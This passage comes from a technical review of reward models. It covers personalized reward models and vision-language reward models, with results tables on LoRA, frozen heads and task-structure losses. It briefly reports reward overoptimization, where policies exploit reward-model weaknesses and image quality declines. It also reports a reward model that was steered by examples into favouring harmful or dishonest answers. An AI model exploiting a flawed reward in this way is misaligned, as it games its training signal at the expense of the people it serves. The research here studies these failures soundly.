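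VPL and PAL had no real benefit for new users here, but they beat the single model on Reddit summaries when the earlier labellers had each supplied 100 comparisons instead of 150. This suggests that they help most when the single model is weak. More comparisons from a new user barely changed the vectors that either method assigned.

LoRe's lead on PersonalLLM is less impressive than it looks because each simulated user was a weighted average of ten existing reward models, which is the structure LoRe assumes. The PRISM result has a more serious problem, described below.

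Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, also choose the questions for each new user. After each choice the person makes, they refit that person's weights by logistic regression, with a penalty on large weights. They then generate the pair of answers for which the person's preference is most uncertain, given their earlier choices. With simulated users, five choices were enough to beat a standard reward model, and 10 to 20 were enough to estimate a person's weights. In a test with real people, the personalized answers beat GPT-4o's default answers 67% of the time. The base reward functions steered the personalized answers but not the default ones, so some of that gain could come from qualities that nearly everyone likes.

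### A formatting bug and a missing personal signal

Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, found that LoRe's published code stored each preferred answer as plain text and each rejected answer as a list. The extra brackets and quotation marks in the rejected answers revealed the label. After the correction, LoRe's accuracy on held-out pairs fell from about 98% to 59%, no better than the pretrained reward model it started from. Correspondence with Bose and colleagues indicated that the bug had affected the published results. The 71.0% on PRISM is therefore unreliable, and the results on the other two datasets need checking.

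Eldagla and colleagues then tried a method that splits each person's weights into a population average and a personal deviation, and penalizes the size of both. Unlike LoRe, it allows negative weights, so one person can dislike what another likes. They compared the methods on 200 people from the Community Alignment dataset, with a median of 225 comparisons each. LoRe predicted 99.5% of its training pairs correctly but only 61% of new ones, while the new method predicted 72.5% of training pairs and 67% of new ones. With the same number of basis functions, the two methods train about the same number of weights, so the penalties probably did more to prevent overfitting than any limit on the number of weights.

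The personal deviations did not measurably improve accuracy, even for people with at least 250 comparisons. Setting all of them to zero changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. For 60 new people, fitting a deviation to 5 comparisons lowered accuracy by 1.2 points. With up to 50 comparisons the loss disappeared, but personalization never beat the population average.

Two checks showed that the method can detect personal preferences when they are strong. With simulated users who often disagreed, each user's own direction was right 91% of the time, compared with 52% for a single shared direction. The method also recovered opposing preferences that Eldagla and colleagues planted in the PRISM data. Real preferences may be weaker, or may depend on features that a linear head on a frozen backbone can't use. LoRA could change those features, but nobody has yet run the same check on a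 LoRA reward model.

### Aplaud and overfitting on personal data

Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aplaud*, provide more evidence on personal adapters, although for predicting survey answers rather than scoring text. They first train an ordinary LoRA adapter on everyone's answers and split its update into UΣVᵀ by singular value decomposition. U and V then stay fixed, and each person gets a small matrix C and a rank-one update ab:

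W′ = W + sU(Σ + C)Vᵀ + ab

Here s is a scaling constant, a is a column vector and b is a row vector. C changes how strongly the shared directions act and how they combine, while ab can add a direction specific to the person. At rank 64, C has 4,096 numbers for each weight matrix. Across all seven matrices in each layer of Mistral 7B, C, a and b together have about 3.5 million weights per person, compared with 168 million for a separate rank-64 adapter.

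Most people in the surveys had only 20 to 40 answers, and longer training often made the predictions worse. Accuracy on questions about trust in science fell steadily from 78.6% after 5 passes through the data to 76.9% after 10. Accuracy also fell on two other surveys but rose slightly on the remaining two. The best rank for the shared adapter also varied.

| Accuracy (%) | Rank 8 | Rank 16 | Rank 32 | Rank 64 | Rank 128 |
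|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender and leadership | 69.6 | 69.4 | 69.9 | 68.8 | 67.2 |
| Trust in science | 76.5 | 78.0 | 77.8 | 78.6 | 77.3 |
| Family and relationships | 63.7 | 65.5 | 66.7 | 65.4 | 62.8 |
| Economic inequality | 48.8 | 49.8 | 49.5 | 49.9 | 50.0 |
| General Social Survey | 50.7 | 49.4 | 46.5 | 46.1 | 44.6 |

Each survey has roughly 600 to 1,000 test answers, so many of these differences could be due to chance. The pattern is clearest in the General Social Survey, where accuracy falls at every step from rank 8 to rank 128. Li and colleagues also reduced the size of C at the two lowest ranks, so the shared rank isn't the only thing that changed.

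In another experiment, Li and colleagues gave each person a separate LoRA adapter on top of the shared one, using Qwen2.5-7B and the trust-in-science questions. Accuracy rose from 73% at rank 1 to 77% at rank 64 and stayed there at rank 128, which goes against the idea that fewer personal weights mean less overfitting. Aplaud reached 78.5% with about as many personal weights as the rank-1 adapter. Reusing directions learned from other people seems to have helped more than keeping the adapter small, though Li and colleagues also tuned one of Aplaud's scaling factors over a wide range of values and reported the best result.

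On trust in science, Aplaud scored 69.1% when it had only a tenth of each person's training answers (about three), which was worse than the 72.1% of the shared adapter alone. With half the answers, Aplaud was only 0.3 points better than the shared adapter.

### Examples in the input

A reward model can also adapt to a person without changing its weights. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* trains a model to read example comparisons before it scores a new answer. Each training input includes 1 to 16 examples. After training, a developer can change how the model scores answers by giving it different examples.

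On RM-Bench, accuracy rose from 60.5% with one example to 67.6% with 8 and 70.8% with 64. An ordinary reward model, trained on the same data but with a larger backbone, scored 70.2% without examples, so it may be the better choice for someone with only a few comparisons. But its standard is fixed, while the model that uses examples can adapt to a new one. When the examples favored the more harmful or dishonest answers, that model picked such answers in up to 89% of new pairs.

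These tests used consistent standards such as safety or correct code, whereas one person's choices may be inconsistent or depend on the topic. Long inputs also require a lot of memory or computation. If 64 comparisons total 32,000 tokens, storing their keys and values for a model like Llama 3 8B takes about 4 gigabytes per person. Storing only the text takes almost no space, but the model then has to process it again for each batch of answers.

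### When a new user resembles no earlier one

A new user's preferences may need output directions that a shared B doesn't contain. The fourth term in Liu and colleagues' bound accounts for this. Fixing it requires retraining B or adding a separate adapter, which takes more comparisons. Their experiments didn't include new users.

User vectors have a similar limit. VPL's encoder may place an unusual person close to a familiar type, and PAL can only mix its existing prototypes. LoRe can't reverse a basis function, so it can represent someone with opposite tastes only if another function already points the other way. Allowing negative weights solves that problem but still can't add a new direction. With few comparisons, Eldagla and colleagues' penalty also pulls the person's scores towards the population average, which is a safe default but obscures what makes the person unusual.

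Aplaud's rank-one update can add a new direction, but it has to learn that direction from one person's answers. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a fully separate adapter may suit such people better. When they trained the shared part on a different group of people, accuracy with Llama 2 7B fell from 79.7% to 76.4% on the trust in science survey and changed by at most about 1 point on the other four. However, both groups answered the same American surveys, so this result is weak evidence of how well the method would work for someone with very different views.

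Putting a person's examples in the model's input can work even if no earlier user had similar tastes, as the reversed standards show. The model still has to infer the person's standard from the examples, and its training may not have prepared it for an unusual mixture of tastes.

Developers can't easily tell whether personalization has worked for one unusual user. With 20 held-out comparisons, accuracy has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, which is much larger than the gain from most of these methods. Developers can measure the average gain over many users and keep the shared reward model for anyone with only a few comparisons.

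## Vision-language reward models

Vision-language reward models have three main uses. They score generated images, either to select the best of several or to train an image generator. They score answers to questions about images. They also reward robots and other agents that act from camera images, usually by measuring how well the current view matches a written goal. ImageReward, one of the first for generated images, overfitted quickly, so its developers froze some layers. Newer reward models start from much stronger backbones, but training on preferences lowers their accuracy at basic visual tasks such as counting objects. LoRA barely reduces this drop in accuracy, but changing the training pairs works much better.

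### Frozen layers in ImageReward and HPS

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ImageReward*, collected rankings of 4 to 9 generated images for each of 8,878 prompts, which gave 136,892 pairs. Their reward model used BLIP, a vision-language model whose text encoder can attend to the image, with a small new network on top to produce the score. The model converged quickly and then overfitted, so they tried freezing different shares of the transformer layers, along with different learning rates and batch sizes. They got the best accuracy with 70% of the layers frozen. Their main text doesn't give the accuracy for other shares, so it is unclear how much freezing helped. Feature distortion may have added to the overfitting, because the new network started with random weights.

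They also varied the size of the training set.

| Prompts in the training set | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 63.1 | 63.2 | 64.7 | 65.1 |

Without any training on preferences, BLIP's similarity score matched people's preferences 57.8% of the time. The first 1,000 prompts, or roughly 15,000 comparisons, brought nearly three quarters of the total gain over that baseline. Disagreement between people probably limited what more data could add, since two labellers in a separate test agreed on only 65.3% of pairs. The backbone mattered about as much as the amount of data, since CLIP trained on 8,000 prompts reached 63.0% accuracy, no better than BLIP trained on 1,000.

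*Human Preference Score* (2023) describes HPS, a reward model made from CLIP in a similar way. Its developers trained the last 10 layers of the image encoder and the last 6 of the text encoder on choices for 20,205 prompts, and froze the lower layers. For *Human Preference Score v2* (2023), Wu, Hao and colleagues had 645,090 training comparisons and trained the last 20 layers of the image encoder and the last 11 of the text encoder. They call freezing the early layers common practice when data are limited.

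Wu and colleagues also measured how often people agree when comparing images. Ten people labelled each group of test images. They agreed on 93% of comparisons between Stable Diffusion 2.0 and GLIDE, a much weaker generator, but on only 65% of those between two versions of Stable Diffusion. In best-of-n sampling, all the images come from one generator, so the reward model mostly has to rank images that people often disagree about.

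Xu and colleagues saw a clear case of overoptimization when they repeatedly fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on generated images that ImageReward scored highly. People preferred the fine-tuned model's images to the original model's in 50% of comparisons after one round, 31% after two and 21% after three.

### LoRA on visual questions

Developers of reward models for answers about images also began by collecting preference pairs and fitting a scorer to them. LLaVA-RLHF, a 2023 project, did this, as Li and colleagues recount in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*. A later project, MM-RLHF, collected 120,000 human comparisons.

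Sidahmed and colleagues included a visual task in their comparison of LoRA and full fine-tuning. They trained reward models based on Google's Gemini Pro on VQAv2, a dataset of questions about images, with human answers. As in their text experiments, they applied LoRA only to the attention matrices.

| LoRA rank | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy compared with full fine-tuning (points) | −1.0 | −0.6 | −1.1 | −1.0 | −1.2 |

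LoRA was slightly less accurate than full fine-tuning at every rank, whereas on text it had sometimes been more accurate. All five figures use the same fully fine-tuned model as the baseline, so one unusually good baseline run would also explain the pattern. The paper's summary table lists a gain of 0.5 points for LoRA, which doesn't match the detailed results. LoRA saved less memory and time than it had on text, using 74% of the peak memory of full fine-tuning and training 1.15 times as fast.

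In the reinforcement learning that followed, full fine-tuning improved the policy's accuracy by 5.5 points, while LoRA improved it by 2.5 to 3.9 points. Rank 32 gave the best LoRA policy but the worst LoRA reward model, so the best rank for one may not suit the other.

### Visual skills lost in preference training

A reward model for generated images has to judge both whether an image follows the prompt and whether people will like it. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, tested the first ability separately. They paired one image with two captions, one right and one wrong, and checked which caption got the higher score. In Winoground, one of the tests, the two captions mention the same things in different arrangements. Others cover position, counting, and small changes to objects or their attributes.

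| Accuracy (%) | Human preferences | All visual tests | Winoground | Position (WhatsUp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 57.1 | 68.2 | 55.4 | 48.9 |
| ImageReward | 65.1 | 68.5 | 56.8 | 52.0 |
| HPS v2 | 65.7 | 66.3 | 54.2 | 50.0 |
| HPSv3 | 66.8 | 76.5 | 66.9 | 85.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the backbone of HPSv3 | 56.6 | 89.4 | 83.4 | 97.0 |

The older reward models were close to chance on position. HPSv3, the latest in the HPS series, did better but was still much worse than its own backbone, a generative vision-language model. Training the backbone on 1.3 million preference pairs raised its accuracy on human preferences by 10 points and lowered its accuracy on Winoground by nearly 17 points.

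HPSv3 differs from its untrained backbone in how its score is produced as well as in its training. Su and colleagues scored the untrained backbone by asking whether the picture was a good image of the caption and using the probability of "Yes", whereas HPSv3 was trained to output a score. Some of the lost accuracy could therefore come from the change in scoring method, even if the backbone still represents the objects and their positions correctly.

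### LoRA and other cautious methods

Su and colleagues then ran their own experiments with a 2-billion-weight Qwen3 model and the ImageReward comparisons. Their "full fine-tuning" trained only the last nine layers of the language model, about a third of its weights, and froze the vision encoder. They compared this with three more restricted methods, which were LoRA at rank 8 and at rank 2 on the same nine layers, and full training of the last four layers. Each method also trained a new linear reward head. They ran each method with three random data orders and tested eight checkpoints per run.

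Rank-8 LoRA kept slightly more visual accuracy than training the nine layers in full, but was slightly less accurate on human preferences. Rank-2 LoRA and training four layers kept a little more visual accuracy still, and were a little less accurate on preferences. All of these methods had much lower visual accuracy than the untrained backbone. The paper shows these results in a figure without exact numbers and doesn't list separate learning rates for the methods. LoRA usually needs a higher learning rate than full fine-tuning, so undertraining may explain some of its lower preference accuracy.

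Visual accuracy was worse at the earlier checkpoints. If the model had been memorizing the comparisons, the damage should have grown with training, so Su and colleagues conclude that the problem isn't simply overfitting. That seems right, but the early results don't prove that the backbone had forgotten anything. The reward head starts with random weights and at first can't turn even good hidden states into a useful score.

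Another of their experiments supports the same conclusion. They trained the model without a new head by applying the Bradley-Terry loss to the probability of "Yes". Visual accuracy stayed near the backbone's at first, then fell only slightly, and remained well above that of the model with a head. Accuracy on human preferences was about 2 points lower. The loss probably contributed to this lower accuracy. The difference between two probabilities can't exceed 1, so the model can never give a label a probability above 0.73. This prevents inflated confidence but limits how well the model can fit clear preferences.

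Su and colleagues also tried averaging the trained weights with the original ones, a common remedy for forgetting. It didn't help, and visual accuracy was especially poor when the mixture consisted mostly of the original weights. This was probably because the head had learned to score the hidden states of the fine-tuned model and no longer fitted those of the mixture. Forgetting in the backbone is a less likely explanation, because a backbone close to the original should have most of its skills.

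### Pairs that share an image

In ordinary preference data, the two images in a pair share a prompt but often differ in style, sharpness and correctness at once. Suppose a reward model's score is the sum of one part for how good the image looks and one for how well it matches the prompt. Image A gets 2 for looks and 1 for the match, and image B gets 0 for both. Training can widen the 3-point gap between them through either part. If the better-looking image is usually the preferred one, a model can do well on such pairs while learning little about the match.

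Su and colleagues therefore added pairs that share an image and differ in the prompt. The part of the score that reflects the image's looks is the same for both prompts and cancels out, so only the match between image and prompt can widen the gap between the scores. They made 37,444 such pairs from existing datasets without new human labels. For the wrong captions, they swapped the attributes of two objects, replaced "left" with "right", or changed a count by one. They mixed the new pairs with 119,765 ordinary pairs and trained the same nine layers with the same loss.

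| Accuracy (%) | Human preferences | All visual tests | Winoground | Position (WhatsUp) | Counting (CVBench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained backbone | 55.3 | 85.4 | 75.9 | 91.2 | 60.4 |
| Ordinary pairs only | 66.3 | 78.4 | 66.8 | 73.2 | 59.0 |
| Ordinary pairs and a question-answering loss | 65.2 | 82.2 | 66.6 | 80.8 | 67.7 |
| Ordinary pairs and shared-image pairs | 66.3 | 85.3 | 71.6 | 92.2 | 71.7 |

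The shared-image pairs brought average visual accuracy back to the backbone's level without lowering preference accuracy. But accuracy on a test of spatial relations fell from 87.3% for the untrained backbone to 78.9% after training on ordinary pairs, and further to 74.5% with the shared-image pairs added.

The question-answering loss trained the model to generate text answers to the original questions in the same visual datasets. This loss, which resembles the text-generation loss that improved Yang and colleagues' reward models for text, recovered about half of the lost visual accuracy. Shared-image pairs did better, perhaps because they train the score directly instead of only preserving the hidden states from which it is computed.

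Most of the visual tests have the same form as the added pairs, which favors this method. Su and colleagues therefore also used a test based on people's judgments of which of two generated images better followed a prompt, and accuracy rose from 62.4% to 68.0%. The pattern also held for a second backbone, SmolVLM2. Its average visual accuracy fell from 76.1% to 69.4% after training on ordinary pairs and reached 73.6% with the added pairs.

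The two reward models differed most in reinforcement learning. Su and colleagues trained the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium against each one and measured the share of its images that had the right objects, counts, colors and positions. With the reward model trained only on ordinary pairs, this share fell from about 46% after 10 iterations to about 39% after 50. With the reward model that used shared-image pairs, it reached 61.5%. A separate model that predicts aesthetic ratings gave both generators' images the same average score. The reward models differed much less in best-of-n sampling. As with Yang and colleagues' text models, a reward model's weaknesses matter more when training can exploit them over many steps.

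### A linear head on a middle layer

Li and colleagues went further and froze the entire backbone, a Qwen3-VL model that also generates text. They trained only a linear head, with 2,048 weights in the smallest version, to score real captions higher than altered ones. A program made most of the altered captions by replacing a color, number or position word, shuffling or dropping sentences, or attaching the end of another image's caption. Building 22,000 pairs this way took 10 seconds on one processor core.

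Reward heads usually take the top layer's hidden state as input, but Li and colleagues found that a lower layer worked best for all four models they tested. The best layer was 4 layers below the top for the 2-billion-weight model, 6 for the 4-billion-weight model and 12 for the two larger ones. With the 4-billion-weight model, using this layer instead of the top one raised accuracy from 57.5% to 63.3% on five categories of the Multimodal RewardBench test set. They chose the layer using labels from that same test set, so the gain may be somewhat inflated. On VL-RewardBench, which they did not use to choose the layer, accuracy rose from 65.9% to 68.0%.

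In one full run, averaging the hidden states of all the answer's tokens was 7.5 points more accurate than using the last token alone. When a long caption has a single wrong word, the hidden states near that word may show the error most clearly.

With the 32-billion-weight backbone, the head scored 72.4% on VL-RewardBench, compared with 65.8% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. Training it took about a thousandth of the computation of full fine-tuning. But when Li and colleagues prompted the same backbone to write a verdict, its accuracy on another benchmark was 64.6%, compared with 59.9% for the head. The head is faster, since it needs only one pass per answer and generates no text.

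### Frozen and unfrozen backbones on 15,000 pairs

The frozen head worked well on altered captions. Compared with the head, full fine-tuning on this data gave lower accuracy on Multimodal RewardBench for the smaller backbones and the same accuracy for the larger ones. The result was quite different for RLAIF-V, a curated dataset of paired answers about images, labeled using AI feedback. Li and colleagues compared the two kinds of data using 15,000 pairs of each and the 2-billion-weight model. The VL-RewardBench column excludes questions that overlap with RLAIF-V.

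| Training pairs | Trained part | New pairs of the same kind (%) | Multimodal RewardBench (%) | VL-RewardBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions with one altered word or phrase | Head | 82.0 | 67.3 | 74.7 |
| Curated answers | Head | 55.1 | 57.7 | 67.2 |
| Curated answers | Head and language model | 63.7 | 68.6 | 72.7 |

On the curated pairs, unfreezing the language model raised accuracy on Multimodal RewardBench by 11 points. Training only the head gave accuracy a little better than chance on new curated pairs. This looks like underfitting, because a head of width 2,048 can't memorize 15,000 arbitrary labels. The unfrozen model trained for nearly seven passes over the pairs, with most of its weights free to change, and was still more accurate than the head alone on new pairs and both benchmarks. At this size, underfitting reduced accuracy more than any overfitting did.

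The 11-point figure includes a category of safety and bias questions in which answer length strongly affects the results. On the five categories that Li and colleagues trust more for comparing heads, unfreezing gained only 7 points, from 54.4% to 61.3%.

The contrast between the datasets probably reflects what the backbone already represents. An altered caption contradicts the image, and the hidden states of a good vision-language model encode this without further training. Two fluent answers can differ in completeness, emphasis and several small errors, which a single linear head may not be able to weigh correctly. Gemma 2B showed a similar pattern on text, where additional comparisons helped LoRA much more than a frozen backbone. Li and colleagues didn't try LoRA, so their results don't show whether a small adapter would have been enough for the curated pairs.

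### Equal scores, different rewards

Li and colleagues also trained two heads on separate subsets of the altered captions. One subset contained the edits that lowered CLIP's similarity score the most, and the other contained the edits that barely changed the score.

| Accuracy (%) | Edits CLIP registers | Edits CLIP barely registers |
|---|---|---|
| Multimodal RewardBench, five categories | 60.3 | 59.7 |
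| VL-RewardBench, hallucination | 78.4 | 72.0 |
| VL-RewardBench, reasoning | 56.8 | 63.4 |

The two heads have similar average accuracy on Multimodal RewardBench, but one is better at detecting descriptions of things that aren't in the image and the other is better at judging reasoning. These differences can cancel out in the average.

A frozen backbone makes it possible to say where the difference comes from. Let h_A and h_B be the hidden states of the preferred and rejected answers, and let p be the probability that the model gives to the label. With a fixed penalty on the squared size of the head's weights w, the loss is lowest when

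w = c × average of (1 − p)(h_A − h_B)

where c is a constant. The head therefore points along the typical difference between preferred and rejected answers in its training pairs, and pairs that it still ranks wrongly count the most. If the edits mostly change visible objects, the head becomes a detector of wrong objects. The optimizer that Li and colleagues used doesn't minimize exactly this loss, so the formula explains the tendency but doesn't predict the trained weights.

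A reward can drift far without a developer noticing, as the head's treatment of answer length shows. The altered captions don't determine how the head should treat length, and the rejected captions were about 5% shorter on average. On the safety and bias questions, the head scored 99.8% with the 2-billion-weight backbone, where it favored short answers, and 18.7% with the 8-billion-weight backbone, where it favored long ones.

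Benchmark accuracy also did not predict how useful a head was in best-of-n sampling. Li and colleagues retrained the head on 3,462 pairs of the policy's own answers, labelled by automatic checks. When this head chose among 16 captions, the share that mentioned an absent object was 5.1 points lower than in the policy's default captions. Two heads trained on altered captions did not reduce this share, although they scored higher on VL-RewardBench (66.9% and 68.2%, compared with 61.5%). The same object check supplied some of the labels and measured the result, so the gain may not extend to other kinds of error. The result still supports testing a reward model on samples from the policy it will be used with.

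### Rewards for agents that act from images

An agent can use CLIP's similarity score as a reward without human comparisons. At each step, the score measures how well the camera image matches a written goal, such as "pole vertically upright on top of the cart". These rewards are often noisy, so two views that are equally close to the goal can get quite different scores.

In *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning*, Koussios, Li and colleagues (2026) reduce this noise using facts about the task that a developer knows in advance. They add rank-2 LoRA matrices to the feed-forward part of CLIP's image encoder and train only these matrices, which contain about 180,000 weights, or 0.2% of the model. They update the matrices once after each batch of experience, using one of two losses.

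One loss uses symmetry. If a pole leans 15 degrees to the left or to the right, the reward should be the same, so a mirrored image should get the same score. An upside-down image should get a different one. The loss is

½ × (spread of rewards over equivalent images) − ½ × (spread of rewards over different images)

where the spread is the standard deviation. Suppose an image gets a reward of 0.30, its mirror image 0.20 and its upside-down version 0.10. The spreads are 0.05 and 0.10, and the loss is −0.025. Training lowers it by moving the first two rewards together and the third away. Without the second term, the model could satisfy the loss by giving every image the same reward.

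The other loss uses distance. When a car has to climb a hill, for example, a small movement should change the reward a little and a large movement should change it more. For each pair of moments in a stretch of experience, the loss compares the relative change in reward with the relative change in the simulator's state, such as the car's position and speed, and penalizes any difference.

Koussios and colleagues tested this on two standard control problems and two simulated robot tasks. They used EPIC to measure the distance between the learned and true rewards. EPIC ignores differences that don't affect the best behavior, and a distance of 0 means the two rewards are equivalent. They also counted how many comparisons an ordinary preference-based method, with the same LoRA matrices, needed to reach the same performance.

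| Task | Loss | Distance before | Distance after | Comparisons saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | Symmetry | 0.43 | 0.28 | 5,608 |
| Driving up a hill | Distance | 0.31 | 0.23 | 670 |
| Reaching with a robot arm | Symmetry | 0.34 | 0.31 | 13,516 |
| Turning a cube in a robot hand | Symmetry | 0.30 | 0.26 | 8,755 |

Agents also learned faster with the adjusted rewards. Averaging CLIP's rewards over the equivalent images, without any training, didn't work as well, so the method does more than smooth out noise.

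A real project would probably save fewer comparisons than reported. A program with access to the true reward, not a person, labelled pairs of consecutive camera images, which are often nearly identical and provide little information. A person comparing carefully chosen moments might need far fewer labels.

In the main experiments, Koussios and colleagues first trained the LoRA matrices on the true reward until the model could partly solve each task, and only then switched to the losses that need no labels. Without this preparation, the method still enabled an agent to learn pole balancing, where ordinary CLIP failed. The method can't help when the original reward has almost nothing to do with the task, because neither loss contains any information about the goal.

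The loss also has to fit the task. For the robot arm, all positions at the same distance from the target should get the same reward, so a loss that ties reward changes to every change of position would wrongly teach the model to reward them differently. The method roughly doubled training time, from 29 to 63 hours for the cube. Every version that Koussios and colleagues trained used LoRA, so the results support the use of task structure but don't show how full fine-tuning with the same losses would compare.
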